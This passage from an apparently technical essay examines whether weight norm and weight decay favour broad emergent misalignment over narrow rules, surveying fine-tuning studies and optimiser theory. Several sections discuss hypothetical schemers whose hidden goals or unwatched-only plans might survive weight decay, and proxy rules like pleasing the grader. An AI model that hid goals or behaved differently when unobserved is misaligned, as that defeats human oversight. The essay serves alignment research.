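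However, the norm hardly matters here. The general solution also has the lower training loss, so training would favor it even without weight decay, which would only add to its advantage.

Soligo and colleagues also tested how well each solution withstands noise. They replaced the learned weights $x$ with

$$x' = \sqrt{1-\varepsilon^2}\,x + \varepsilon\,y,$$

where $y$ is random noise perpendicular to $x$. If $y$ has the same length as $x$, so does $x'$, and the test changes the direction of the weights but not their norm. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$, for instance, 99.5% of the original vector remains. The narrow solution's loss rose faster with all three adapters. This suggests that the general solution occupies a broader region of weight space, which is evidence about volume rather than norm. The two needn't agree, but here they favour the same solution.

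Finally, when the researchers removed the KL penalty from narrow models and continued training, the models became generally misaligned. The lower training loss could explain this even if the norm had no effect. Conversely, adding the penalty to a generally misaligned model eventually makes it narrow.

### Why the narrow rule might fit worse

A rule about medicine fits medical data worse than a rule about everything, possibly because the narrow rule applies only "if the question is medical", and the model can't always classify questions reliably. For example, a question about jaw pain might be medical or dental.

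Suppose the next word of a bad answer has a probability of 0.8 if the model is being harmful and 0.01 if it isn't. A model that is always harmful has a loss of $-\log 0.8$, or about 0.22. A model that assigns a 95% probability to the question being medical, and hedges accordingly, gives the word a probability of about 0.76 and has a loss of 0.27. If the model doesn't hedge and misclassifies 2% of the questions, each mistake has a loss of 4.6, and the average loss rises to 0.31. Always being harmful avoids this extra loss because harmful answers on other subjects are never penalized in training.

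Language models are very good at recognising medical questions. A model could also treat every doubtful case as medical, which would remove most of the extra loss without making the model harmful on questions about politics or money. Hedging is therefore a better explanation for why bad medical advice might spread to dentistry than for why it spreads to almost everything.

The type of adapter could also matter. A steering vector is poorly suited to learning a conditional rule because it adds the same numbers for every question, so any difference in behavior between questions has to come from how later layers respond. A rank-one LoRA adapter is less restricted because the size of its addition depends on its input and could be larger for medical questions. The general solution was more efficient with that adapter too, so the steering vector's limitations can't be the whole explanation.

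### Personas from pretraining

The other main explanation starts with pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text. That text contains many characters who are harmful in several ways at once, so a model that predicts them well probably represents this kind of character. Fine-tuning on bad advice might make the model act more like that character.

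*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) identifies features inside models that correspond to such personas. It also finds that fine-tuning on incorrect advice causes broad misalignment, while fine-tuning on correct advice in the same domains doesn't.

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports a more direct test, using a small set of directions found in a model's activations before fine-tuning. Removing these directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning reduced broad misalignment from 27.7% to zero. Adding them to a model that had never had the harmful fine-tuning raised misalignment to as much as 45.4%. Removing them from the weight updates only reduced misalignment from 27.7% to 26.6%. Broad misalignment therefore seems to depend on a representation that exists before fine-tuning, but not on one particular way of changing the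 weights.

If so, the adapter only has to point to that representation, which it can do with a small norm because the signal is strong. Two further measurements fit this, since they show that a small change in the weights has an unusually large effect on behaviour. For a given norm, the general solution changes the model's predictions on pretraining text more than the narrow one does. It also moves the model's answers about twice as far from the chat model's, even on medical questions.

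The two explanations are compatible, since uncertainty about the condition could account for the narrow solution's higher loss and an existing persona for the general solution's smaller norm. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) adds some support for the persona explanation. The researchers first trained a model to respond under a special prompt as it would under its default one, then taught it new behaviours under the special prompt. In all nine conditions, the behaviours spread more widely than they did without the first step.

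### A norm measured from the chat model

Soligo and colleagues measured the size of the change from the chat model, not the size of the whole network's weights. Weight decay can favour different solutions depending on which of the two it penalises. Suppose a weight in the chat model is 10, and fine-tuning could either raise it to 11 or lower it to 8. A penalty on the adapter, which stores the change, favours 11 because the change is smaller, while a penalty on the full weight favours 8. The experiment is therefore evidence about fine-tuning with a penalty that pulls the model back towards its starting point, but not about which behaviour would have the lower representation cost in a network trained from scratch.

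The experiment also didn't find the smallest change that produces each behaviour, so a narrow solution with a smaller norm might exist. It compared the solutions that training happened to reach, and the narrow one was trained with an extra KL penalty. Training had to reduce this penalty as well as fit the medical data, so a higher loss on that data isn't surprising. The layer also matters. Adapters at layers 29 to 31 sometimes learned a narrow solution without the KL penalty, though those models rarely gave the bad advice they were supposed to learn.

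The experiment compares a broad rule with a narrow one, and an intended objective could be either, so the result doesn't show that proxies generally have smaller norms than intended objectives. If the designer had wanted bad advice on medicine and nothing else, general harmfulness would be the proxy, and it had the smaller norm. But nobody wanted the narrow behaviour, which was only what the data specified. When the designer wants honesty, the intended objective is the broader one, since "be honest" is broader than "be honest when someone might check". If broader rules tend to have smaller norms, the intended objective could then have the smaller norm.

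The models also weren't pursuing hidden goals. In slides for a talk with the same title as the paper, Soligo and colleagues describe emergent misalignment as obvious, non-agentic and non-deceptive, and worry more about generalisations that nobody has noticed. They acknowledge that their measures lack a strong theoretical basis, that they haven't tested whether these measures can predict how a model will generalise, and that they did no pretraining experiments to check their ideas about where the general solution comes from.

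### How general the misalignment is

Several papers from 2026 question how robust emergent misalignment is, or whether "general" is the right word for it, partly because of how it is measured. Most studies use a small set of questions and a language model as judge, and count an answer as misaligned if its score falls below a fixed threshold. Domingues and colleagues point out that each of these choices can change the reported rate. They tested eight models on 3,202 items covering eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, discrimination and dangerous content, and found that models with nearly the same overall rate could misbehave in quite different ways. They still found emergent misalignment, which was almost absent in control models trained on the same prompts with good answers.

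Fine-tuning on harmless data can also produce some apparent misalignment. *Position* (2026), a critique of research that describes models in human terms, reports that after fine-tuning on a dataset of aesthetic preferences, 54 of 918 coherent answers (5.88%) counted as misaligned. An earlier study had found a rate of 4.01% after fine-tuning on explicitly misaligned code. A rate of a few per cent may therefore reflect a general weakening of a model's safety training. The 40% that Soligo and colleagues found is harder to explain this way, although the models and judges were different.

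Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, reproduced emergent misalignment with risky financial advice, then tried to undo it with safe advice. Forty safe examples seemed to be enough, and the model then stayed aligned even when they tried to misalign it again. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and when the researchers matched the lengths, they could misalign the model again. They conclude that existing demonstrations may overstate how robust the effect is. Superficial features of the data could also affect the size of the weight change, and so distort norm comparisons. This is less of a concern for the narrow and general solutions above, because both were trained on the same bad medical answers, though the narrow one was also trained on advice from other domains.

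Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) raise a more basic challenge in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*. Before harmful fine-tuning, they measured how far each of 822 test prompts lay from the training prompts in the model's activations. After fine-tuning, the model gave more harmful answers to the closer prompts. The rank correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset, where −1 would be a perfect inverse ordering. This average uses the layer with the strongest correlation in each case, but the pattern appeared across many layers.

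The same paper gives evidence against a single "misalignment direction" shared by all these models. The directions were similar for models trained on advice or ordinary chat, but not for models trained on code. Trying to correct a model trained on bad medical advice with the direction from a model trained on insecure code raised its misalignment rate from 4.48% to 15.28%, while using the medical model's own direction lowered the rate to 1.30%. By contrast, *Shared Parameter Subspaces and Cross-Task Linearity in Emergently Misaligned Behavior* reports that weight changes from different harmful tasks are very similar. This similarity may hold mostly among datasets with a similar format.

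Li and colleagues present their findings as evidence against a wholesale switch to an evil persona. When they told the models to be evil, harmfulness had no consistent relationship with distance. I think this refutes a complete switch but not a weaker account, in which fine-tuning strengthens a persona more in some contexts than in others.

The general solution in the norm comparison extends beyond medicine but has limits, and its efficiency may not carry over to data in another format. In reply to an earlier objection, Soligo said that whether emergent misalignment exists seems to be a question of definitions. Under the experiment's definition, going from a bad vitamin recommendation to harmful answers on non-medical questions counts as broad because the subject is different.

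### When models do learn a condition

Other experiments help separate the effect of training loss from that of the norm. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that misalignment mostly rose as training loss fell. They also varied the learning rate in several ways to look for a model that fitted the narrow data equally well but stayed better aligned elsewhere, and found no strong example. These results are consistent with the general solution having the lower loss, whatever its norm.

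In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), models learned an average of 93% of the insecure-code task before emergent misalignment appeared. In five of the seven runs that became misaligned, stopping early avoided the misalignment and kept at least 90% of the task performance. If models learned the general rule first because it needed smaller weights, one might expect misalignment to appear earlier. The general rule may mainly help reduce the last part of the loss, or a general tendency may have grown throughout training but remained too weak for the judge to count.

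Given the right data, models readily learn to behave differently under particular conditions. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were for fish and contained poison. The rest were safe. The model gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions, but when they changed "I feel bored on a road trip" to "I feel bored on a fishing trip", 8.7% of the answers were misaligned. In another experiment, they mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful answers. With 20% insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time when asked for a Python string and less than 0.4% of the time otherwise.

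The safe examples gave the unconditional rule a high training loss, which outweighed any advantage it had in norm. Moving the coin in some levels raises the training loss of "go right" in the same way. The models learned to give harmful answers when the sea was mentioned, but the harm was still broad within that context. The poison in the training data appeared only in recipes, yet mentioning the sea also led to other kinds of harmful answer.

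### Whether broad good behaviour is cheap too

If a model represents helpful characters as well as harmful ones, training it on good behaviour in one domain might improve its behaviour in others for the same reason. In the simplest linear picture, a vector $v$ that makes the model more harmful when added to the activations makes it less harmful when subtracted, and $v$ and $-v$ have the same norm.

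There is some evidence that good behaviour trained in one domain spreads to others. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) replaced 5% of a model's reinforcement learning data with health conversations that rewarded traits such as honesty and caution. The model did better than a comparison model on 17 of 19 evaluations unrelated to health, with an average gain of 11.3 percentage points. For example, it cheated less on impossible coding tasks. In a related experiment with conversations from many domains, rewarding general helpfulness instead of the beneficial traits produced no significant gains, so the conversations alone don't explain the improvement.

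In *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas*, Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026) started with a small model trained only to be helpful, which gave unsafe answers to over 90% of harmful requests. They fine-tuned it on safe answers about either harassment or illegal acts, along with ordinary helpful answers. Even in the least successful version, the rate of harmful answers on a broad safety test fell by about 56 percentage points. Part of this drop could come from learning to refuse, which is also a simple, broad rule. But models trained on answers written from a particular ethical viewpoint, such as consequentialism, tended to endorse other statements of that viewpoint, which refusal wouldn't explain.

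Good behaviour that spreads easily may also be easy to undo. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports on four models whose pretraining data contained different descriptions of AI. Some behaved much better than others at first, but all four became misaligned after fine-tuning on each of three harmful datasets. Jagadeesh and colleagues had more success with a model whose score on a misalignment test fell by 0.08 after fine-tuning on bad medical advice, compared with 0.36 for a baseline. But the baseline had not gone through reinforcement learning, so the resistance might come from reinforcement learning in general rather than from the beneficial traits.

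These results all concern behaviour and don't show how large a weight change good behaviour needs. Researchers could easily reverse the bad medical advice experiment by training a helpful-only model on good health answers, once freely and once with a penalty on changes to its behaviour on other topics, then comparing the norms at equal loss. A small norm for broad goodness still wouldn't rule out the proxy "say what the grader likes", because it and "be good" are both broad rules that fit the same answers. Comparing the two would require training data on which they agree and test questions on which they disagree.

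## Whether training acts on differences in norm

Even if "be good" needs smaller weights than "say what the grader likes", a model could still learn the second rule, because weight decay may act too slowly to matter or may not lead to the smallest norm.

The speed is easy to calculate. Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Effective Learning Rate Governs Loss Dynamics in Language Model Pretraining*, write the decoupled form of weight decay as

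$$W \;\leftarrow\; (1-\eta\lambda)\,W - \eta\,U,$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $\lambda$ is the decay and $U$ is the optimiser's update for reducing the training loss. With a learning rate of 0.0001 and a decay of 0.1, each step shrinks every weight by one part in 100,000. A weight that receives no gradient therefore halves in

$$\frac{\ln 2}{\eta\lambda} = \frac{0.693}{0.00001} \approx 69{,}000 \text{ steps}.$$

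Fine-tuning for 1,000 steps at these settings would shrink the weight by only 1%. Training runs also usually lower the learning rate, which slows the decay. If the rate falls linearly from 0.0001 to zero over 100,000 steps, the weight keeps 61% of its size, compared with 37% at a constant rate.

A chain of weights decays faster than a single weight because its strength is the product of all its weights. A chain of ten loses half its strength in about 6,900 steps if none of its weights receives a gradient.

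### When a goal's weights receive gradient

The case for erosion is strongest for parts of the network that never affect behaviour in training. For example, a schemer might have a plan that becomes active only when nobody is watching. Changing the weights that store the plan wouldn't change the training loss, so they would receive no gradient from it, and weight decay would slowly shrink them. Any weights the plan shares with useful parts of the network would persist.

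A hidden goal that motivates good behaviour affects the loss. Suppose a schemer wants paperclips, and its network also represents staples with a signal twice as strong. Let $p$ be the weight on paperclips and $q$ the weight on staples, and suppose the schemer behaves well as long as its total motivation, $p + 2q$, is 1. It starts with $p = 1$ and $q = 0$. As weight decay shrinks $p$, the motivation falls slightly below 1, and the gradient then increases both weights, with twice as large a push on $q$ as on $p$. After 69,000 steps of plain gradient descent, $p$ is about 0.6 and $q$ about 0.2. They eventually settle near 0.2 and 0.4, where the squared norm is 0.2 instead of 1.

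This is the drift from paperclips to staples that Ngo predicts, but paperclips still supply a fifth of the motivation at the end.

Reinforcement learning can even strengthen a hidden goal if the goal's weights helped to produce an action that earned more than the critic predicted.

### A different minimum under AdamW

AdamW, a common optimiser for language models, combines decoupled decay with updates that divide each weight's gradient by its typical recent size. Call that size $a_i$ for weight $w_i$. The updates and the decay cancel when

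$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial w_i} = -\lambda\,a_i\,w_i.$$

If the $a_i$ stay roughly constant, this is the condition for a minimum of the loss plus $\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum a_i w_i^2$, not of the loss plus a multiple of the squared norm. The penalty is weaker on weights that usually have small gradients.

Switching from plain gradient descent with weight decay to AdamW can change which goal supplies most of the motivation. Suppose one goal relies on a single signal of strength 3 and another on five signals of strength 1, with one weight for each signal. To supply a total motivation of 1 alone, the single-signal goal needs a squared norm of 1/9 and the five-signal goal needs 1/5. Plain gradient descent with weight decay settles on a mixture in which the single-signal goal supplies 64% of the motivation. Under AdamW, if the noise in all the gradients comes from the same source, each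 gradient's typical size is proportional to its signal. All six weights then settle at 1/8, and the five-signal goal supplies 62.5% of the motivation despite its larger norm.

AdamW also lets a very weak gradient hold a weight in place against decay. With a decay of 0.1, a weight of 0.01 stays where it is if its average gradient is a thousandth of the gradient's typical size. *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026) describes a related effect early in training, in which AdamW can memorise the training data under decay strong enough to prevent memorisation by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which follows the gradient on a small random batch of examples at each step.

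If a weight's gradients are pure noise, its old value fades at the usual rate, but the noise keeps it from settling at zero. With independent updates of typical size 1, the weight ends up fluctuating with a typical size of $\sqrt{\eta/2\lambda}$, or about 0.022 at the settings above.

### Stopping before the minimum

Even with an exact norm penalty, gradient descent may take too long to reach the smallest norm. In *Learning sparse features can lead to overfitting in neural networks*, Petrini, Vanden-Eijnden and colleagues (2022) tested this in networks with one hidden layer. They fixed the length of each neuron's incoming weights and put a very weak L1 penalty on the outgoing ones, which has the same minimum as a squared penalty on all the weights. With four or eight training points on a circle, gradient descent found the minimum-norm solution. With many points, training became so slow that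 they couldn't run it to convergence.

The test error levelled off long before the weights did, so for some purposes it may not matter that the weights were still changing. However, when Petrini and colleagues removed the norm penalty and used the equivalent of very small starting weights, gradient descent found a solution that also relied on few neurons but didn't have the smallest norm. A solution that relies on few neurons is therefore not necessarily the one a norm penalty would select.

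### Layers whose size doesn't matter

A more basic problem is that when normalisation follows a layer, the norm of the layer's weights is a poor guide to the function the network computes. Suppose a layer with weights 3 and 4 turns a positive input $x$ into $3x$ and $4x$, and a normalisation step rescales this pair to length one. The next layer receives 0.6 and 0.8. Weights of 0.3 and 0.4 would give the same result, but their squared norm is 0.25 instead of 25.

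Decay still affects how such a layer learns. Only the direction of its weights matters, and an update turns short weights further than long ones. An update of length 0.01 turns a weight vector of length 10 by about 0.001 radians and one of length 1 by about 0.01. Liu and colleagues credit van Laarhoven's 2017 work with the resulting effective learning rate for optimisers like Adam,

$$\eta_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\eta}{\|W\|},$$

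where $\|W\|$ is the length of the weight vector. Shrinking the weights makes the layer learn faster without making its function any simpler.

The norm also depends on the training settings. In a fully normalised layer the gradient is perpendicular to the weights, since lengthening or shortening them doesn't change the loss. Perpendicular updates lengthen the weights while decay shortens them, and the two effects balance when

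$$\|W\|^2 \approx \frac{\eta\,\|U\|^2}{2\lambda}.$$

For updates of a given size, halving the decay doubles the squared norm at this balance, whatever function the layer computes. But the layer may not stay at this balance. *When Does Scale-Invariant Optimization Become Unstable?* (Amin, 2026) solves a small normalised regression model exactly and finds that the balance is unstable at a constant learning rate, so training repeatedly moves away from it and returns.

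Much of the fall in a network's total norm can come from normalised layers. *Weight-norm Criticality* (2026) tracked the norm of each layer in a small network at four strengths of weight decay. The norms of the two normalised layers fell much further than that of the output layer, which is the only one whose norm affects the function.

Weight decay also erodes unused goals differently in normalised layers. It shrinks all of a layer's weights by the same factor, and normalisation cancels the change. An unused goal stored in such a layer therefore weakens only relative to weights that gradient updates maintain, and it keeps its full strength if the gradient disappears.

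Li (2026), in *Low-Rank Decay for Grokking in Scale-Invariant Transformers*, argues that this can leave a network stuck after it memorises its training data. Li trained a two-layer transformer with heavy normalisation on addition modulo 97, using 40% of the possible problems. After 3,000 steps with ordinary decay, its test accuracy was still below 50%. Li then tried a form of decay that subtracts the same amount from every singular value of a weight matrix, which changes the direction of the weights as well as their size. Test accuracy passed 95% within 3,000 steps.

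Li describes this as a preliminary draft, with little evidence beyond modular addition and no repeated runs to rule out chance. Ordinary weight decay also worked when it was strong and the network had more training data. Parts of a real transformer are not fully normalised, and the size of their weights still matters.

### Drifting to a smaller norm

Theory and small experiments show that weight decay reduces the norm once a network fits its data. *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (Boursier, Pesme and Dragomir, 2025) proves that training with very weak decay has two phases. The network first follows the path it would take without decay, until it reaches a set of solutions that fit the data. After a time of about $1/\lambda$, it starts to drift along this set in the direction that reduces the norm fastest. At the settings above, that time is about 100,000 steps.

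In the smallest example, *The Geometry of Grokking* (2025) trains a model $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + w_3x_3$ to add three numbers, using only 1 + 1 + 1 = 3. Any weights that sum to 3 fit this data. Weights of 3, 0 and 0 implement a proxy that triples the first number and ignores the others. Their squared norm is 9, compared with 3 for the intended function, whose weights are 1, 1 and 1. Starting from the proxy, weight decay moves the model in a straight line towards the intended function. At the settings above, it would be halfway there after 69,000 steps, with weights of 2, 0.5 and 0.5. If the designer had wanted to triple the first number, the same drift would move the model away from the intended function.

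In this theory, weight decay has almost no influence on which solution the network finds first. If the network learns a proxy while fitting the data, a smaller norm for the intended function helps only if training continues long enough afterwards and the norm can keep falling along a path from the proxy to the intended function. Boursier and colleagues tested the theory on synthetic regression tasks. Their proof excludes classifiers that can separate their training data perfectly, because without decay the weights of such classifiers grow forever.

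The drift is visible in grokking experiments partly because they often use strong weight decay. *First-Passage Prediction of Grokking Delay* (2026) calculates that once a network has memorised its data and its gradients are small, each step multiplies the squared norm by about $(1-\eta\lambda)^2$. *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* conjectures that a network generalises when its weight norm has fallen to between 30% and 50% of its value at memorisation. That fall would take about 700 to 1,200 steps with a learning rate of 0.001 and a decay of 1, but about 69,000 to 120,000 steps with a learning rate of 0.0001 and a decay of 0.1.

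However, the weight norm at which networks generalise varies with weight decay, so it isn't a fixed property of the task. Truong and colleagues found norms of about 49, 55 and 63 at decay strengths of 3, 1 and 0.3. At a decay strength of 3, the norm hardly changed over a tenfold range of learning rates, while the time to generalise changed sevenfold. Circuit efficiency alone wouldn't explain the dependence on decay, which looks more like the result of a balance between weight decay and gradient updates.

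### Losing rank and not regaining it

SGD with weight decay also pushes weight matrices towards low rank, for a reason that has little to do with the task. In a fully connected layer, the gradient from one example has rank at most one, so a batch of $B$ examples adds at most $B$ to the rank of the weights. Weight decay shrinks the contribution of old batches. After enough training, the matrix is close to a sum of recent updates, and this sum can't have a very high rank if there are few updates in it.

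Galanti, Gupte and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing the Implicit Bias of Regularized SGD in Rank Minimization*, turn this into a bound. To within a relative error of $\varepsilon$, the matrix has rank at most

$$\frac{m\,B\,\log(2/\varepsilon)}{2\eta\lambda},$$

where $m$ is the number of places in each example to which the layer applies its weights. Here $\lambda$ multiplies the squared norm in the loss, so each step shrinks the weights by $2\eta\lambda$. The theorem assumes that the size of the matrix settles down.

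In their image classifiers, including a small vision transformer, the rank fell with smaller batches, higher learning rates and stronger weight decay. Without weight decay, batch size hardly affected the rank. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* also found lower ranks under stronger decay, until the decay was so strong that the weights collapsed.

Galanti and colleagues acknowledge that the bound is loose even for small networks, and it would be useless for a language model. With a million tokens (short pieces of text) in each batch, a shrinkage of 0.00001 per step and an error of 0.1, the bound on the rank is 300 billion, far more than any weight matrix could have. The bound also doesn't cover AdamW, which divides each entry of the gradient by a different number and so can raise the gradient's rank.

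Galanti and colleagues also found that the push towards low rank had only a marginal effect on generalisation.

SGD can permanently lower the rank of a deep linear network. *Implicit bias of SGD in $L_2$-regularized linear DNNs* (Wang and Jacot, 2023) studies networks that fill in the missing entries of a matrix. These networks have local minima of different ranks, and ordinary gradient descent can get stuck at one whose rank is too high. Wang and Jacot prove that, when the weight decay and learning rate are small enough, SGD always has some chance of jumping to a lower rank but no chance of jumping back.

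The jumps go one way because weak directions can't recover. Suppose a direction has strength $s$ in each of three layers. The loss gradient on one layer's strength is scaled by the strengths of the other two, so it strengthens the direction at a rate $cs^2$, while weight decay shrinks it at a rate $\lambda s$. The direction therefore shrinks whenever $s$ is below $\lambda/c$. A network that lost a distinction in this way might not relearn it, even if doing so would reduce the training loss.

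The time a jump takes is much less certain. In one experiment, a three-layer network filling in a 2-by-2 matrix dropped to rank one after about 2,000 steps, and only then could it recover the missing entry. On a harder version, none of five three-layer networks jumped within 5,000 steps, but all five four-layer networks did. These runs used learning rates of 0.2 or more and a penalty strength of 0.1. Wang and Jacot warn that the average wait can easily be "absurdly large".

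### What happens in language models

Most of the evidence from language models concerns how fast they learn. Liu and colleagues trained a 124-million-parameter model using AdamW with a weight decay of 0.1, then again from the same starting weights without decay. With the original learning rate, the second run's loss followed a clearly different course. When they adjusted the learning rate to match the first run's effective rate, the two losses differed by 0.0048 on average, less than the 0.011 to 0.016 difference from changing just the random starting weights or the order of the data.

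Without weight decay, the weights grow and the effective learning rate falls too early. Weight decay seems to affect the loss mostly by slowing this growth. In another run, the researchers let the weights grow faster late in training than they would with a weight decay of 0.3, and the final loss was lower. The larger norm helped because it reduced the effective learning rate at a useful time.

In all 26 comparisons, which used models of 100 million to one billion parameters, runs with the same effective learning rate had losses within 0.005 of each other on average. Normalisation doesn't fully explain this match, because transformers also have skip connections, embeddings and output layers, where the size of the weights matters. Fixing the adjustable scales in the normalisation layers made the model less sensitive to weight size, but it also made the match about 3.5 times worse. Liu and colleagues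 don't yet have an explanation.

These results weaken the assumption that weight decay helps language models by finding functions with small norms, but they don't rule out an effect on goals. Liu and colleagues caution that matched losses don't imply matched representations or performance on other tasks. A follow-up experiment could train both models on data that fits two rules, then test them where the rules disagree. If the model with decay chose the lower-norm rule more often at the same effective learning rate, that would be evidence that the norm has a separate effect.

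It is hard to say how much erosion to expect in the most capable current models. How much a weight without gradient erodes depends on the decay strength multiplied by the sum of the learning rates over all the steps after the goal forms. Developers of these models mostly don't publish the decay settings, and nobody knows when in training the goal would form.
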